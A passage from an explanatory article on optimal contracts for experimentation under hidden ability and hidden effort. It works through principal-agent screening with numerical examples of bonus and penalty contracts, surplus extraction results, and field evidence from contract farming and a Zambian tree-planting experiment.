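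If the investor knows the safe payoff, she compensates the firm for it, adds the small profit share, and keeps almost everything. If she knows the project's chances but not the safe payoff, she has to leave the firm a rent. She then funds too few firms and stops too many of the funded ones early. In one illustration, a good project earns 6 with chance 1/2 in each period, exploring costs the investor 1 per period, and safe payoffs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. A project known to be good earns 2 per period on average after the investor's outlay, so every firm with a safe payoff below 2 should explore. The investor funds only those below 1.5, because to attract a firm with a higher safe payoff she would have to pay all the others more as well.

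### When knowing the project's chances is worth nothing

When both facts are hidden, the firm often earns nothing extra from knowing more about the project, and the same illustration shows why. Take a single period and let q be the probability that the project is good. An investor who knew q would offer 1.5q to any firm that explored, and firms with safe payoffs below 1.5q would accept. An investor who doesn't know q can't offer this as a fixed sum, because every firm would exaggerate its chances, but she can offer half the revenue. The revenue is 6 with probability q/2, so a firm expects 1.5q without having to report q, and the same firms accept. For example, with q = 0.8 and a safe payoff of 1.1, a firm gains 0.1 whether or not the investor knows q.

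An even split works here because safe payoffs are spread evenly. For other distributions, the investor may have to offer a choice between a larger fixed payment and a larger bonus for each success. Firms with better projects value the bonus more, so firms will choose the contracts meant for them only if the bonuses for better projects are at least as large as those for worse ones. Expected pay must then rise with q at a constant or increasing rate.

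Whether the investor wants to pay in this way depends on the distribution of safe payoffs. The share of firms at or below a given safe payoff, divided by the density of firms at that point, measures how much extra the investor must pay firms she would have funded anyway in order to attract slightly costlier ones. Gomes and colleagues prove that private knowledge of the project's chances is worth nothing to the firm if and only if this ratio is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as safe payoffs rise. The condition holds for evenly spread payoffs, where the ratio is a straight line, and for many other standard distributions. It is hard to verify in practice because it concerns the curvature of a distribution that the investor can't observe directly.

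If the ratio is strictly convex, the investor would like expected pay to flatten out as q rises, but no menu of bonuses can do that, so she offers the same contract to many different firms. The proof covers contracts that involve no randomisation and never restart exploration once it stops. In the extreme case where one period of work reveals whether the project is good, she offers one contract to every firm. Its expected pay is a straight line in q, while the pay she would have chosen had she known q is a curve that bends downwards. The line lies above the curve for poor and excellent projects and below it for middling ones. A firm with a middling project therefore loses by having private information, which can never happen when the firm has only one secret.

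All of this works only if the investor can see whether the firm is exploring. As Gomes and colleagues point out, the firm with the highest safe payoff among those she funds earns nothing above that payoff. If she couldn't see what it was doing, it would do better to take the fixed payment and keep running its safe business.

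## Why hidden ability and hidden effort together leave the able agent a rent

Neither solution works when the principal can see neither the agent's ability nor his effort. Suppose she offers to sell the project at both prices, 0.2795 for six periods of work and 0.0951 for five, and asks the developer to take the contract that fits him. A high-ability developer who takes the five-period contract gives up a sixth period worth 0.0002 and pays 0.1844 less. He keeps 0.184, or $184,000 if a success is worth $1 million.

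Paying for work fails because an unobserved agent can accept 0.12 per period for six periods, do nothing and keep the 0.72. Both types would do this, and the project would never succeed. To get any work, the principal has to reward success, and that reward is worth more to the agent who succeeds more often.

She could still get efficient work from both types. If she sold the project to anyone for 0.0951 with no deadline, each type would buy it and stop at his own efficient time. But her profit would be only 0.0951, compared with 0.1505 if she could tell the types apart. If she asked 0.2795 instead, only the high type would buy, and since the agent is the high type with probability 0.3, her expected profit would fall to 0.0839. Getting efficient work from both types therefore leaves the high type a large rent, and she has to decide how much efficiency to give up to reduce it.

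### The principal's problem

The principal loses nothing by offering just two contracts, CH for the high type and CL for the low type. Let UH(C) be the most that a high type can expect to earn from a contract C when he chooses for himself when to work, and let UL(C) be the same for a low type. She chooses the two contracts and a plan of work for each type, aH and aL, to maximise

μ0 × (her profit from the high type) + (1 − μ0) × (her profit from the low type).

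She has to respect three constraints for each type.

| Constraint | High type | Low type |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | aH is a best plan for him under CH | aL is a best plan for him under CL |
| Participation | UH(CH) ≥ 0 | UL(CL) ≥ 0 |
| Self-selection | UH(CH) ≥ UH(CL) | UL(CL) ≥ UL(CH) |

The effort constraints come from moral hazard, since the principal can only recommend a plan that the agent would choose anyway. The self-selection constraints come from adverse selection, but moral hazard affects them too, because what a high type would earn under the low type's contract, UH(CL), depends on how he would work under it.

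To calculate the able developer's rent, the principal has to know when he would work if he took the contract meant for a less able one. He can work or not in each period, so a five-period contract allows 32 plans, and the one he would choose depends on the payments she is trying to set. Textbook screening problems avoid this difficulty. If a shop sells a large and a small package, a customer who buys the one meant for someone else just gets the quantity inside it.

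### Why neither type always works longer

The problem would be much easier with single crossing, meaning that one type wants to work at least as long as the other under any contract. If that were the high type, the principal could assume that he would work to the end of any contract that kept the low type working. Halac and colleagues show with a two-period contract that she can't assume this.

Their example uses a penalty contract, in which the agent receives money up front and then pays charges for failure. This loses no generality. The *Supplementary Appendix for "Optimal Contracts for Experimentation"* proves that every contract has an equivalent penalty contract and an equivalent bonus contract, because the agent cares only about the total he receives in each possible outcome. For instance, bonuses of 0.75 for success in period 1 and 0.7875 for success in period 2 give the same totals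 as an advance of 0.75, a further 0.0375 after a first failure and a charge of 0.7875 after a second.

If a contract charges the agent 0.7875 for failing in both periods and nothing for a first failure, both types work in both periods. Suppose instead that the agent receives 2.5 after a first failure and pays 4 after a second. The final charge is large enough to make either type work in period 2, so only period 1 is in doubt. The payoffs below leave out the advance, which doesn't affect the choice.

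| Plan | Low type | High type |
|---|---|---|
| Work in both periods | −0.969 | −0.679 |
| Idle in period 1, work in period 2 | −0.980 | −0.660 |

The low type works in both periods, but the high type idles in period 1. He is confident enough of succeeding in period 2 that he would rather fail once, collect the 2.5 and then try to avoid the charge.

This can happen because the two types weigh a future charge differently. On a good project, working in period 1 saves the agent from the final charge only if his work in period 2 would have failed. That has chance 0.8 for the low type and 0.7 for the high type. For every unit that the principal adds to the final charge, she can therefore cut the first-period charge by up to 0.8 without weakening the low type's incentive to work in period 1, but by only 0.7 for the high type. If she cuts it by an amount between the two and makes the changes large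 enough, the high type stops working in period 1 and the low type carries on. (If the parties discount, both limits are multiplied by δ.)

Under a simple sale with no deadline, the order is reversed, with the high type working for up to six periods and the low type for up to five. Neither type is always more willing to work, so the principal has to allow for any work plan.

### Keeping the low type out of the high type's contract

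One of the two self-selection constraints, the one that keeps the low type from taking the high type's contract, is nevertheless easy to satisfy. To leave the high type a rent of 0.184 and have him work for up to six periods, the principal could advance him 0.905 and require a repayment of 1 if he never succeeds. A low type who took this contract would lose 0.0002, so the constraint holds, but by a very small margin.

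The principal can make the contract less attractive to the low type at no cost to herself. Over six periods of work, the high type fails with probability 0.294 and the low type with probability 0.410. If she doubles the repayment due on failure to 2 and raises the advance by 0.294, the high type's expected payoff stays the same, but the low type now loses 0.119 on average. Each further unit of repayment, with the advance again raised by 0.294, costs the low type another 0.116, so she can make the contract as unattractive to him as she likes.

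The high type still works efficiently, because a larger repayment only strengthens his incentive to work and the contract ends after period 6. That deadline now matters, since with a repayment of 2 he would otherwise want to continue longer than is efficient. Like the sale, the method works only if the agent is risk neutral and able to pay.

### Why the reverse is impossible

To keep the high type from taking the low type's contract, the principal would need terms that are fair to an agent who succeeds at the low type's rate but bad for one who succeeds more often. Charging the agent for success achieves this when she can see effort, but when effort is hidden, the low type would avoid the charge by idling.

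A more general argument rules out every other scheme as well. Suppose the high type takes the low type's contract and works at random in each period with probability λL/λH, which is 2/3 in the example. On a good project, his chance of success in each period is then 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2, the same as for a low type who always works. On a bad project, both always fail. Each outcome is therefore as likely for him as for the low type, so he expects the same payments whatever the contract specifies.

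But the imitator does only two-thirds of the work. Under a five-period contract, the low type works for 3.69 periods on average and the imitator for 2.46, which saves the imitator 0.148. The low type won't sign unless he expects at least zero, so the high type can expect at least 0.148 from any contract under which the low type works for up to five periods. The high type doesn't have to randomise, because his random plan is an average of definite plans, and the best of those must do at least as well.

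The high type can usually do better than imitation. In the sale at 0.0951, he earns 0.184 by working in every period. A better pay schedule can reduce this rent, but not below 0.148.

The low type can't imitate the high type in the same way, because he would have to work with probability 1.5. Hidden effort therefore lets an able agent pass for a less able one, but not the reverse. If the principal could see effort, she would notice that the imitator was idle a third of the time and could fine him.

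### Bets that only one type would accept

The harsh repayment belongs to a family of schemes developed for auctions. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Crémer and McLean, 1985) gives conditions under which a seller can take the full surplus from buyers whose valuations she doesn't know. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) shows exactly when this is possible for a single object. The seller uses what bidders know about one another. A bidder who values the object highly may also expect his rivals to value it highly, so the seller can offer him a bet on their bids that would look bad to a bidder with a low valuation.

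Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, set out the construction for a finite number of types.

1. For each type, the seller looks for a bet that is worth exactly zero given what that type believes, and that has a negative expected value for every other type.
2. She charges the type everything he would otherwise gain and attaches the bet to the price. He still expects zero.
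3. She scales the bet up until the expected loss exceeds anything another type could gain by paying that price.

The bets exist if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs, a condition called convex independence. Riordan and Sappington (1988), in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information*, found a similar result for a buyer facing one seller with private costs, if a public signal correlated with those costs arrives later.

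In the developer's case, the signal is whether and when he succeeds. If he receives an advance of 0.294 and must repay 1 after six failures, a high type breaks even on average and a low type loses 0.116. When the principal could see effort, she could also offer the reverse bet, which is fair for a low type and loses money for a high type.

When effort is hidden, each type can raise his chance of failure by idling. In a five-period contract, the low type can choose any chance from 0.462 to 1, and the high type any chance from 0.334 to 1. The low type cannot choose 0.334, so the principal can still bet on it. But the high type can choose 0.462, and he can also match the low type's chance of succeeding at each date.

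Obara (2003), in *The Full Surplus Extraction Theorem with Hidden Actions*, studied this weakness in a different setting, where agents choose hidden actions before they learn their types. Besides convex independence, full extraction then requires that a type's beliefs after the prescribed action not be a weighted average that includes the beliefs an agent could acquire by deviating. In one of Obara's examples, two bidders can pay to learn about their own value for an object or pay the same amount to steal the other's information. To take the full surplus, the seller must make each bidder's payment depend heavily on the other's report. The more it does, the more a bidder gains by stealing the information behind that report.

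With this extra requirement, if there are n agents, each with the same number of types and K possible actions, full extraction is typical only if K is at most n − 1. With two agents, even two possible actions are too many. Without hidden actions, full extraction is typical whenever all agents have the same number of types. But Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, traced the result without hidden actions to the set of prior beliefs that economists had considered, which leaves out some mixtures of its own members. When the set includes all such mixtures, full extraction is generally no longer typical.

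Obara also found a way for the principal to take almost the whole surplus. The principal asks agents to randomise over all their actions and to report both their type and the action they took. Each combination of type and action then serves as a separate type, and the bets exist again for almost all information structures. The randomisation can be as close as the principal likes to the efficient plan, so she gives up very little surplus. In the published version, Obara concludes that hidden actions create a big gap between exact and approximate extraction.

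This method doesn't generally help the principal in the developer's case. It works because an overlap in beliefs that arises by coincidence usually disappears once agents randomise. The two developers' beliefs overlap for any λL below λH, because the low type's odds are a weighted average of the odds that the high type gets from his various plans.

### How much each type works

Halac and colleagues use both arguments to prove their main result on efficiency. In any optimal menu, the high type works for its efficient number of periods, TH = tH, and the low type works for at most its efficient number, TL ≤ tL. Textbook models of adverse selection usually have the same pattern, with an efficient outcome for the best type and distorted outcomes for the others.

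The result holds whichever type should stop first. The proof shows that the principal never gains by making the low type's contract too long, even if a high type learns so fast that he should stop before the low type. In that case, the principal might hope that a longer contract would reduce the high type's rent, since he wouldn't want to work all the way through it.

**The low type works whenever his contract lets him.** If he would idle in some period, the principal can bar him from working then and move that period's payment to the period before. This changes nothing for either of them, but it can only make that contract worse for the high type, who might have worked in that period.

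**The principal can ignore two of the constraints.** The first is the high type's participation constraint. By the imitation argument, he earns at least as much from CL as the low type does, and the low type earns at least zero. So if the high type prefers his own contract to CL, he also prefers it to walking away. The second is the low type's self-selection constraint, which a harsh enough repayment in CH will always satisfy.

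**She leaves no more than she has to.** If the low type expected more than zero, she could lower his advance. If the high type strictly preferred his own contract to CL, she could lower his advance too. The low type therefore earns nothing, and the high type earns exactly what he could get from CL. Writing SH and SL for the total surplus that each type produces, her expected profit is

μ0 × SH + (1 − μ0) × SL − μ0 × UH(CL).

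The high type works for the efficient length of time. His rent, UH(CL), depends only on the low type's contract, so how long he works under CH affects the principal's profit only through SH, which is largest when he stops at tH. She can always set a repayment large enough to keep him working until then.

**The low type never works longer than is efficient.** Suppose the low type's contract lasts six periods, one more than is efficient, and requires a repayment of 1.058 if he never succeeds, which is just enough to keep him working in period 6. Now suppose the contract instead ends after the fifth period and requires a repayment of 0.966 at that point.

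The new repayment is 0.966, which is what a low type with a good project would have expected to lose under the old contract after failing in period 5. He would have spent 0.12 on one more period of work and then had a 0.8 chance of paying 1.058. Effort matters only if the project is good, so his incentive to work in periods 1 to 5 is unchanged.

The change hurts a high type with a good project. Previously, after a fifth failure, he could work once more and have only a 0.7 chance of paying 1.058, for an expected total cost of 0.860. Now he pays 0.966, which is 0.106 more. If the project is bad, both types are certain to fail, so the change affects them equally. The principal adjusts the advance so that the low type's expected payoff is again zero, and the same adjustment cancels the effect of the change on the high type when the project is bad.

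Whatever plan the high type would follow in the shorter contract, he would be better off following it in the longer contract and then working in period 6. He loses least if he works in all five periods of the shorter contract. His loss is then 0.106 times the chance that the project is good and he still fails, which is 0.8 × 0.7^5 = 0.134, so his rent falls by at least 0.014. If his plan includes idle periods, he loses more because he is more likely to reach the end of period 5 without a success.

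Removing the period also raises the low type's surplus by 0.003, because his sixth period wasn't worth its cost. The principal's total gain is at least 0.7 × 0.003 + 0.3 × 0.014, or about 0.006. She can repeat the step for any contract that lasts longer than five periods.

Once the low type's contract is at the efficient length, removing another period still reduces the high type's rent but also sacrifices some surplus. The principal gains only if the rent she saves exceeds the surplus she loses. Because she can only remove whole periods, even one may be too many, and she then keeps the efficient length. Halac and colleagues show that if the periods become ever shorter, she always stops the low type at least a little too soon.

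The proof establishes how much each type works but not the payments in the low type's contract. If the parties discount the future, it also doesn't establish whether the low type works in consecutive periods from the start or with gaps.

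## What the optimal contract pays, and when

In the running example, the high type should work for six periods and the low type for five. Halac and colleagues work out the payments in full for cases like this, where the high type should work longer. They first fix the number of periods the low type is to work, TL, and find the contract that gets this work from him while leaving the high type the smallest possible rent. They then compare values of TL. In the example, the most profitable value is 3.

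### Two ways to write one contract

Every contract has an equivalent bonus contract and an equivalent penalty contract. In each possible outcome, all three give the agent the same total in present value. A three-period project has four possible outcomes: success in period 1, 2 or 3, or no success.

The principal chooses four numbers in either kind of contract: a transfer at signing, plus three bonuses in a bonus contract or three charges in a penalty contract. Any set of totals therefore corresponds to exactly one contract of each kind, and Halac and colleagues show how to construct both in their supplementary appendix.

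- **As a bonus contract.** The transfer at signing is the total that the agent gets if he never succeeds. Each bonus is the extra that he gets by succeeding on that date.
- **As a penalty contract.** The advance is the total that he gets by succeeding in period 1. After each failure he pays the difference between succeeding in that period and succeeding in the next one. The last charge is the difference between succeeding in the final period and not succeeding at all.

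Suppose the low type pays 0.0195 at signing and receives 0.834 for a success within three periods. Before the cost of his work, he gains 0.815 if he succeeds and loses 0.0195 if he doesn't. He would have the same totals if he received 0.815 at signing and repaid 0.834 after a third failure.

### Working back from the last period

Many payment schedules would keep a low type working for three periods, and the best one makes him just willing to work in each period.

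In the last period, T, the bonus only has to cover that period's effort. After two failures, the low type's chance of success is 0.144, so the bonus is c / (βT × λL) = 0.12 / 0.144 = 0.834.

For earlier periods, compare two plans for an agent who has worked and failed so far. He can work now and idle next period, or idle now and work next period. Under both plans he has worked exactly once more by the end of the two periods, with the same chance of having succeeded and the same belief if he has failed. The plans differ only in timing. If he waits, he pays for his effort a period later and also collects any bonus a period later. He is indifferent between them when

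βt λL × bt − c = δ × (βt λL × bt+1 − c),

which rearranges to

bt = (1 − δ) × c / (βt λL) + δ × bt+1.

Comparing these two plans is enough because next period's bonus makes an agent who works now indifferent between working again and idling.

Each bonus is thus a weighted average of the bonus that would cover the current period alone and the bonus for the next period. If the agent is very impatient, the current-period term gets most of the weight and the principal can treat each period almost separately. If he doesn't discount, all the bonuses equal the last one, as in the two-period contract.

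| Period | Bonus covering that period alone | Bonus, δ = 1 | Bonus, δ = 0.5 | Charge for failure, δ = 1 | Charge for failure, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.834 | 0.780 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.394 |
| 3 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.834 |

The charges in the equivalent penalty contract follow from the same comparison. The agent saves (1 − δ) × c by postponing a period's work. To cancel that saving, the charge for failing now, multiplied by his chance of avoiding it by working, must equal (1 − δ) × c. In each period t before the last, the charge is therefore (1 − δ) × c / (βt λL), which rises slowly as he becomes more pessimistic.

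In the last period the agent can only drop the work, not postpone it. Dropping it saves him all of c, so the charge jumps to c / (βT λL). At δ = 0.5 the charge more than doubles, from 0.394 to 0.834. At δ = 1 postponing saves him nothing, so the principal needs no charge until the last period.

### Why the principal should not pay more than this

A larger bonus would also keep the low type working, and the principal could recover its cost by charging him more at signing. But a high type who took the same contract would gain from the change.

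If the principal raises the bonus from 0.834 to 0.934, she can also raise the price. A low type who works for three periods succeeds with probability 0.390, so he still breaks even if the price rises by 0.039. A high type succeeds with probability 0.526, so he gains 0.053 from the larger bonus and pays only 0.039 more, which raises his rent by 0.0135. The principal does not want to pay less than 0.834 either, because the low type would then stop before period 3.

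The same holds if the principal hides the excess in the timing of payments. Suppose δ = 1 and the contract charges 1 for a third failure, 0.166 more than necessary. To leave the low type's earlier incentives unchanged, it also pays him 0.1325 after a second failure. On a good project he has a 0.8 chance of failing in period 3, so the extra charge costs him 0.8 × 0.166 = 0.1325 on average, which the payment offsets. A high type has only a 0.7 chance of failing, so he gains 0.0166 on average. He reaches that point on a good project with probability 0.392, so the arrangement is worth at least 0.0065 to him. On a bad project both types always fail, and the advance adjusts equally for both. By removing the extra charge and the payment that offsets it, the principal takes back that 0.0065.

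Halac and colleagues' proof makes this adjustment wherever the low type has more incentive than he needs. The proof uses penalty contracts because a smaller charge in one period weakens the incentive to work in that period and all earlier ones, and the principal can restore the earlier incentives by changing only the previous period's charge. With bonus contracts, she would have to lower every earlier bonus too, because a smaller bonus in one period strengthens the incentive to work in earlier ones.

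A similar argument shows that the low type should work in consecutive periods from the start, which the result on stopping times did not establish. Suppose his contract let him work in periods 1, 3 and 4 but not in period 2. The principal could move the last two periods of work forward by one period, or cancel them. If the parties discount, moving them forward raises the present value of the surplus they produce and of the rent they create by the same proportion. If the surplus is larger than the rent, she gains by moving them forward, and if the rent is larger, she gains by cancelling them, so she has no reason to keep the gap.

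### Checking what the high type would do

The rent calculation assumed that a high type who takes the low type's contract would work in all three periods. As the example with a payment of 2.5 after a first failure showed, some contracts that keep a low type working would not keep a high type working in every period.

Halac and colleagues start by guessing that a high type who took the low type's contract would work in every period. They replace his self-selection constraint with a weaker one, which requires only that he prefer his own contract to taking the low type's and working in every period. The weaker constraint allows more menus of contracts, so the principal's best profit under it is at least as high as under the original. If the best menu under the weaker constraint also satisfies the original one, it is optimal.

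Under these charges, a high type works in all three periods. The charges are set so that a low type who idles now and works next period saves exactly as much as he expects to lose from the delay. His chances of success in the three periods are 0.160, 0.152 and 0.144. A high type who has worked throughout has chances of 0.240, 0.221 and 0.199, and his chances are higher still if he has idled. When the parties discount, delay therefore costs him more than it saves, so he prefers to work early. He also works in the last period, because a 0.199 chance of 0.834 is worth 0.166 and a period of work costs 0.12. Without discounting, the order in which he works and idles doesn't matter to him, but each of the three periods is still worth working.

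This check depends on the order of the efficient stopping times. The low type never works more than tL periods, and when tH is greater than tL, the high type still has a higher chance of success than the low type at that point. If the high type should stop first, the guess can be wrong.

### The two offers

With no discounting, the best menu for the developer in the example contains these two offers.

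| | Offer meant for the low type | Offer meant for the high type |
|---|---|---|
| Price at signing | 0.0195 | 0.143 |
| Payment for success | 0.834, within three periods | 1, within six periods |
| Low type's expected gain | 0 | −0.048 |
| High type's expected gain | 0.137 | 0.137 |

If a success is worth $1 million, the low type pays $19,500 for the chance to earn $834,000, and the high type pays $143,000 for the chance to earn the full million over a longer time. The high type produces a surplus of $279,500 under his own contract. The principal can't charge him all of that, because he could earn about $137,000 by taking the low type's contract, so she charges the difference.

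The high type is indifferent between the two offers, and the low type strictly prefers his own. If the principal worries that the high type might pick the low type's offer, she can lower the high type's price slightly.

Her expected profit is 0.102, compared with 0.1505 if she could see either the developer's ability or his effort. At these figures, the menu earns her only about 7% more than selling the project to anyone for 0.0951.

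Except at special parameter values, the low type's contract is unique among bonus contracts, and its penalty version is unique among penalty contracts, because both its length and its payments affect the high type's rent. Many contracts would work for the high type, since his only needs to keep him working for six periods, leave him a rent of 0.137 and deter the low type. For example, the principal can raise his price and his payment for success together, which has the same effect as the harsher repayment that deters the low type.

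All this assumes that the principal offers the low type some work. *Clarifications for "Optimal Contracts for Experimentation"* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) adds that if she excludes him, the high type has no other contract to choose and earns no rent.

### Selling the project and buying back the result

Halac and colleagues interpret the bonus contract as a sale with buyback, in which the principal fixes the buyback price for each date in advance. When ability is known, she can buy back at the full value of 1. With hidden ability, she pays the low type only 0.834, since a higher price would mostly benefit a high type posing as a low one. If the parties discount the future, the price rises with the date of success, up to the deadline.

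The principal pays more for a later success, though she doesn't value it more, because an agent who has failed several times is harder to motivate. She can pay less for an earlier success because the agent is impatient. After discounting, the later payment is always worth less to him, so he gains nothing by holding back a finished result.

The penalty version has the same totals but is harder to enforce. Once the low type has his advance of 0.815, he can only lose. At the start of period 3, after two failures, he expects to lose 0.834 by staying, counting both the work and the likely repayment, so he would leave if he could keep the money. Under the bonus contract, he has already paid his 0.0195, and the most he can still lose is his effort. The rest of the contract is worth 0.0195 to him at first, 0.007 after one failure and zero after two, so he never has a reason to leave early.

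An advance therefore works only if the principal can collect from an agent who has failed, and a bonus works only if the agent trusts her to pay when he succeeds.

### Seeds and books

Halac and colleagues give contract farming as a real example of sale with buyback. A company sells a farmer seeds, fertiliser or pesticides and agrees to buy the crop at set prices if it meets certain standards. Nobody knows at first whether a new seed will do well on a given farm, the company can't watch the farmer's work, and farmers differ in skill.

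The resemblance is loose. Desiere, Vellema and colleagues (2017) define contract farming more broadly, as a sales arrangement made before production in which the firm provides resources or services. They reviewed 26 cases in 13 developing countries and found that the packages varied widely. Often the firm advances the inputs on credit, with the crop as security, because the farmer can't borrow elsewhere. Such a farmer starts with something he must repay, so his contract is closer to the penalty contract.

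Farmers' dislike of risk is a simpler explanation for fixed prices, but a model where everyone is risk neutral leaves it out. *Contract Farming and Rural Transformation* (Arouna, Michler and Lokossou, 2019) reports a field experiment in Benin in which every contract improved welfare and productivity, and the simplest had nearly as large an effect as those with extra features. The paper suggests that once a fixed price had removed the price risk, farmers could deal with their other problems themselves. If that is right, farm contracts may contain fixed prices for reasons unrelated to hidden ability.

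The rise in bonuses over time is the prediction that would set this theory apart, but it may be hard to detect. At δ = 0.9 the low type's three bonuses are 0.822, 0.830 and 0.834, a rise of 1.5% over the contract. A company that paid the same bonus throughout would lose very little, so flat bonuses in the data would be weak evidence against the model.

Publishing contracts resemble the penalty version. An author receives an advance, which the publisher can reclaim if he misses the deadline or the manuscript isn't good enough. Advances and deadlines vary widely between authors, and publishers try to judge an author's chances when they set them. This fits the idea of different contracts for different abilities, although judging an author's chances is not quite the same as offering a menu of contracts and letting the author choose.

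In the theory, the low type must repay slightly more than he was given if he fails. In the example, he receives 0.815 and must repay 0.834. An author who only has to return his advance pays nothing on balance if he fails. His contract is equivalent to a bonus contract that he pays nothing to sign, and with a bonus of 0.834 it leaves even the low type a rent of 0.0195.

### Tree planting in Zambia

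Halac and colleagues hoped field experiments would test their contracts, and they cited one whose findings they considered consistent with their results. In *Technology Adoption Under Uncertainty*, Jack, Oliva and colleagues (2015) studied Zambian cotton farmers who could plant *Faidherbia albida*, a tree that enriches the soil. Most of the work falls in the first year, but the full benefits take seven to ten years to arrive.

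Oliva, Jack and colleagues offered each of 1,314 farmers a pack of 50 seedlings, according to a later draft under the same title. They randomly assigned groups of farmers to pay all, two thirds, a third or none of the full price of 12,000 kwacha, about $2.60 or a day's wage. Each farmer also drew a scratch card with a reward of up to 150,000 kwacha, about $30, payable if at least 35 of the trees were alive a year later. About half of the farmers learned their reward only after deciding whether to take the seedlings. Anyone could abandon the trees without penalty.

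Like the sale with buyback, the contract had a price at signing and a payment for success, and the experiment varied both. The price affected who took the seedlings but had little effect on what happened to them. Among farmers who had to pay in full, 71% took a pack, compared with 97% of those offered it free. Of the farmers who paid in full and took the pack, 26% reached 35 trees and 37% had none left, compared with 25% and 36% of all takers.

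The reward did change farmers' behaviour. Of those who took the seedlings, 13% reached the target with no reward on offer, 21% with a reward of up to 70,000 kwacha and 32% with a larger one. The effect was the same whether or not they had known the reward when they decided to take the seedlings. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, concludes in *The Timing and Effectiveness of Subsidies for Agricultural Technology Adoption in Zambia* that rewards for keeping trees alive may work better than cheap seedlings.

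Halac and colleagues' theory predicts that paying for results induces hidden effort, but so does almost any theory of moral hazard. The experiment didn't test what is distinctive about their contracts. Each farmer received one take-it-or-leave-it offer, drawn at random, so nobody chose from a menu. The reward came once, at the end of the year, so it could not rise with the date of success. Tree survival has no date of success anyway, because the farmer has to keep the tree alive for the whole year. The researchers also didn't try charging for failure or shortening the deadline.

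The farmers' uncertainty also differed from the agent's. In the model, the agent learns from his own failures whether the project is possible. The Zambian trees would not show their benefits for years, so farmers learned little about whether planting them was worthwhile. They learned instead how hard it would be to care for the trees, as family members fell ill or other crops needed attention. A farmer learns this whether or not he works on the trees, so idling doesn't leave him with the private optimism that, in the model, raises the pay needed to get the agent to work.

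Oliva and colleagues attribute the results to this uncertainty. Buying seedlings gives a farmer the option to grow trees if the year turns out well, and because he can abandon them without penalty, more uncertainty makes the option more attractive. They estimate that 26% more farmers took the seedlings than would have if they had to commit in advance to a number of trees. The published article by Oliva, Jack and colleagues (2020) also concludes that uncertainty raises take-up, lowers average tree survival and makes subsidies for take-up less cost-effective.

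The principal gains by offering a menu of two contracts only if people know something about their own prospects when they choose. The Zambian farmers seem to have known little. Their observable characteristics explained about 4% of the variation in tree survival, and neither the price nor advance knowledge of the reward separated those who would follow through from those who wouldn't. Farmers elsewhere may differ, as Oliva and colleagues note Jack's finding that farmers in Malawi did select themselves into a tree-planting contract according to their future costs.

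## How early the less able agent is stopped

It is efficient for a low type to work for five periods, but under the principal's best menu he stops after three. Each period she adds to his contract, up to the fifth, increases the surplus from his work, but it also makes the contract more attractive to a high type, which raises the high type's rent. She adds a period only if the extra surplus, weighted by the chance that the agent is a low type, is at least as large as the extra rent, weighted by the chance that he is a high type.

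### The price of one more period

Suppose the low type's contract lasts two periods and the principal considers adding a third. In the penalty version, the low type repays 0.7875 after a second failure under the two-period contract. Under the three-period contract, he repays 0.834, and only after a third failure.

On a good project, a low type who has failed twice now spends 0.12 on another period of work and then has a 0.8 chance of paying 0.834. He expects to lose 0.787 in total, the same as before. A high type posing as a low type has a 0.7 chance of paying, so he expects to lose 0.704, which is 0.083 less. He reaches this point on a good project with probability 0.392, so the third period raises his rent by 0.0327. On a bad project, the change affects both types equally.

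In their supplementary appendix, Halac and colleagues derive the change in her profit when she extends the low type's contract from T periods to T + 1. The formula applies when the high type should work longer than the low type. With its terms grouped, it is

change in profit = δ^(T+1) × [(1 − μ0) × extra surplus − μ0 × extra rent].

The extra surplus comes from one more period of a low type's work. It is β0(1 − λL)^T (λL − c) − (1 − β0)c, the same expression that determined the efficient stopping time. The extra rent is what a high type posing as a low type gains from the longer contract:

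extra rent = bonus for period T + 1 × β0(1 − λH)^T × (λH − λL).

The first term is the bonus a low type needs in that period, which is c divided by his chance of success after T failures. The middle term is the chance that the project is good and a high type has failed T times. The last term is the high type's advantage over a low type in one period of work. For the third period, the product is 0.834 × 0.392 × 0.1 = 0.0327.

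The table applies the formula to the example. If the principal offers the low type no work, her profit is 0.0839, all of it from the high type.

| Period added | Extra surplus from a low type | Extra rent for a high type | Surplus × 0.7 | Rent × 0.3 | Profit with this many periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0600 | 0.0280 | 0.0180 | 0.0939 |
| 2 | 0.0272 | 0.0441 | 0.0190 | 0.0132 | 0.0997 |
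| 3 | 0.0170 | 0.0327 | 0.0119 | 0.0098 | 0.1017 |
| 4 | 0.0088 | 0.0245 | 0.0061 | 0.0074 | 0.1005 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.0186 | 0.0016 | 0.0056 | 0.0965 |

The surplus column shrinks because each failure makes the project look worse, and it reaches zero at about the efficient stopping time. The rent column shrinks because a high type has probably succeeded before the later periods arrive. But it falls more slowly, since the bonus has to rise, and it never reaches zero. By period 5, an extra period produces eight times as much rent as surplus.

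### Where the lost profit goes

The principal's profit of 0.1017 is 0.0487 below the first-best 0.1505. Of this gap, 0.0410 is the high type's expected rent, which is his rent of 0.137 multiplied by his probability of 0.3. The other 0.0077 is the surplus lost by stopping the low type before his fourth and fifth periods.

If a success is worth $1 million, the principal loses $48,700 on average, of which $41,000 goes to the agent. Only 5% of the efficient surplus is lost to both of them. A principal who cared about total surplus would let the low type work for all five periods, but this one stops the low type earlier to keep more of the surplus herself.

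The shorter contract is also the main reason the menu does better than selling the project to anyone for 0.0951. If the principal kept the low type at work for five periods but paid him the smallest bonus that motivates him, she would earn 0.0965, a gain of 0.0014. Stopping him after three periods adds another 0.0052, because it saves 0.0129 in rent and reduces surplus by 0.0077.

### When able agents are common

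The principal pays the rent only to high types, so the more high types she expects, the earlier she stops the low type. The formula gives the cut-offs for the example.

| Chance that the agent is a high type (μ0) | Periods of work for the low type | Low type's chance of success | High type's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.107 | 5 | 0.538 | 0.180 |
| 0.107 to 0.264 | 4 | 0.472 | 0.161 |
| 0.264 to 0.341 | 3 | 0.390 | 0.137 |
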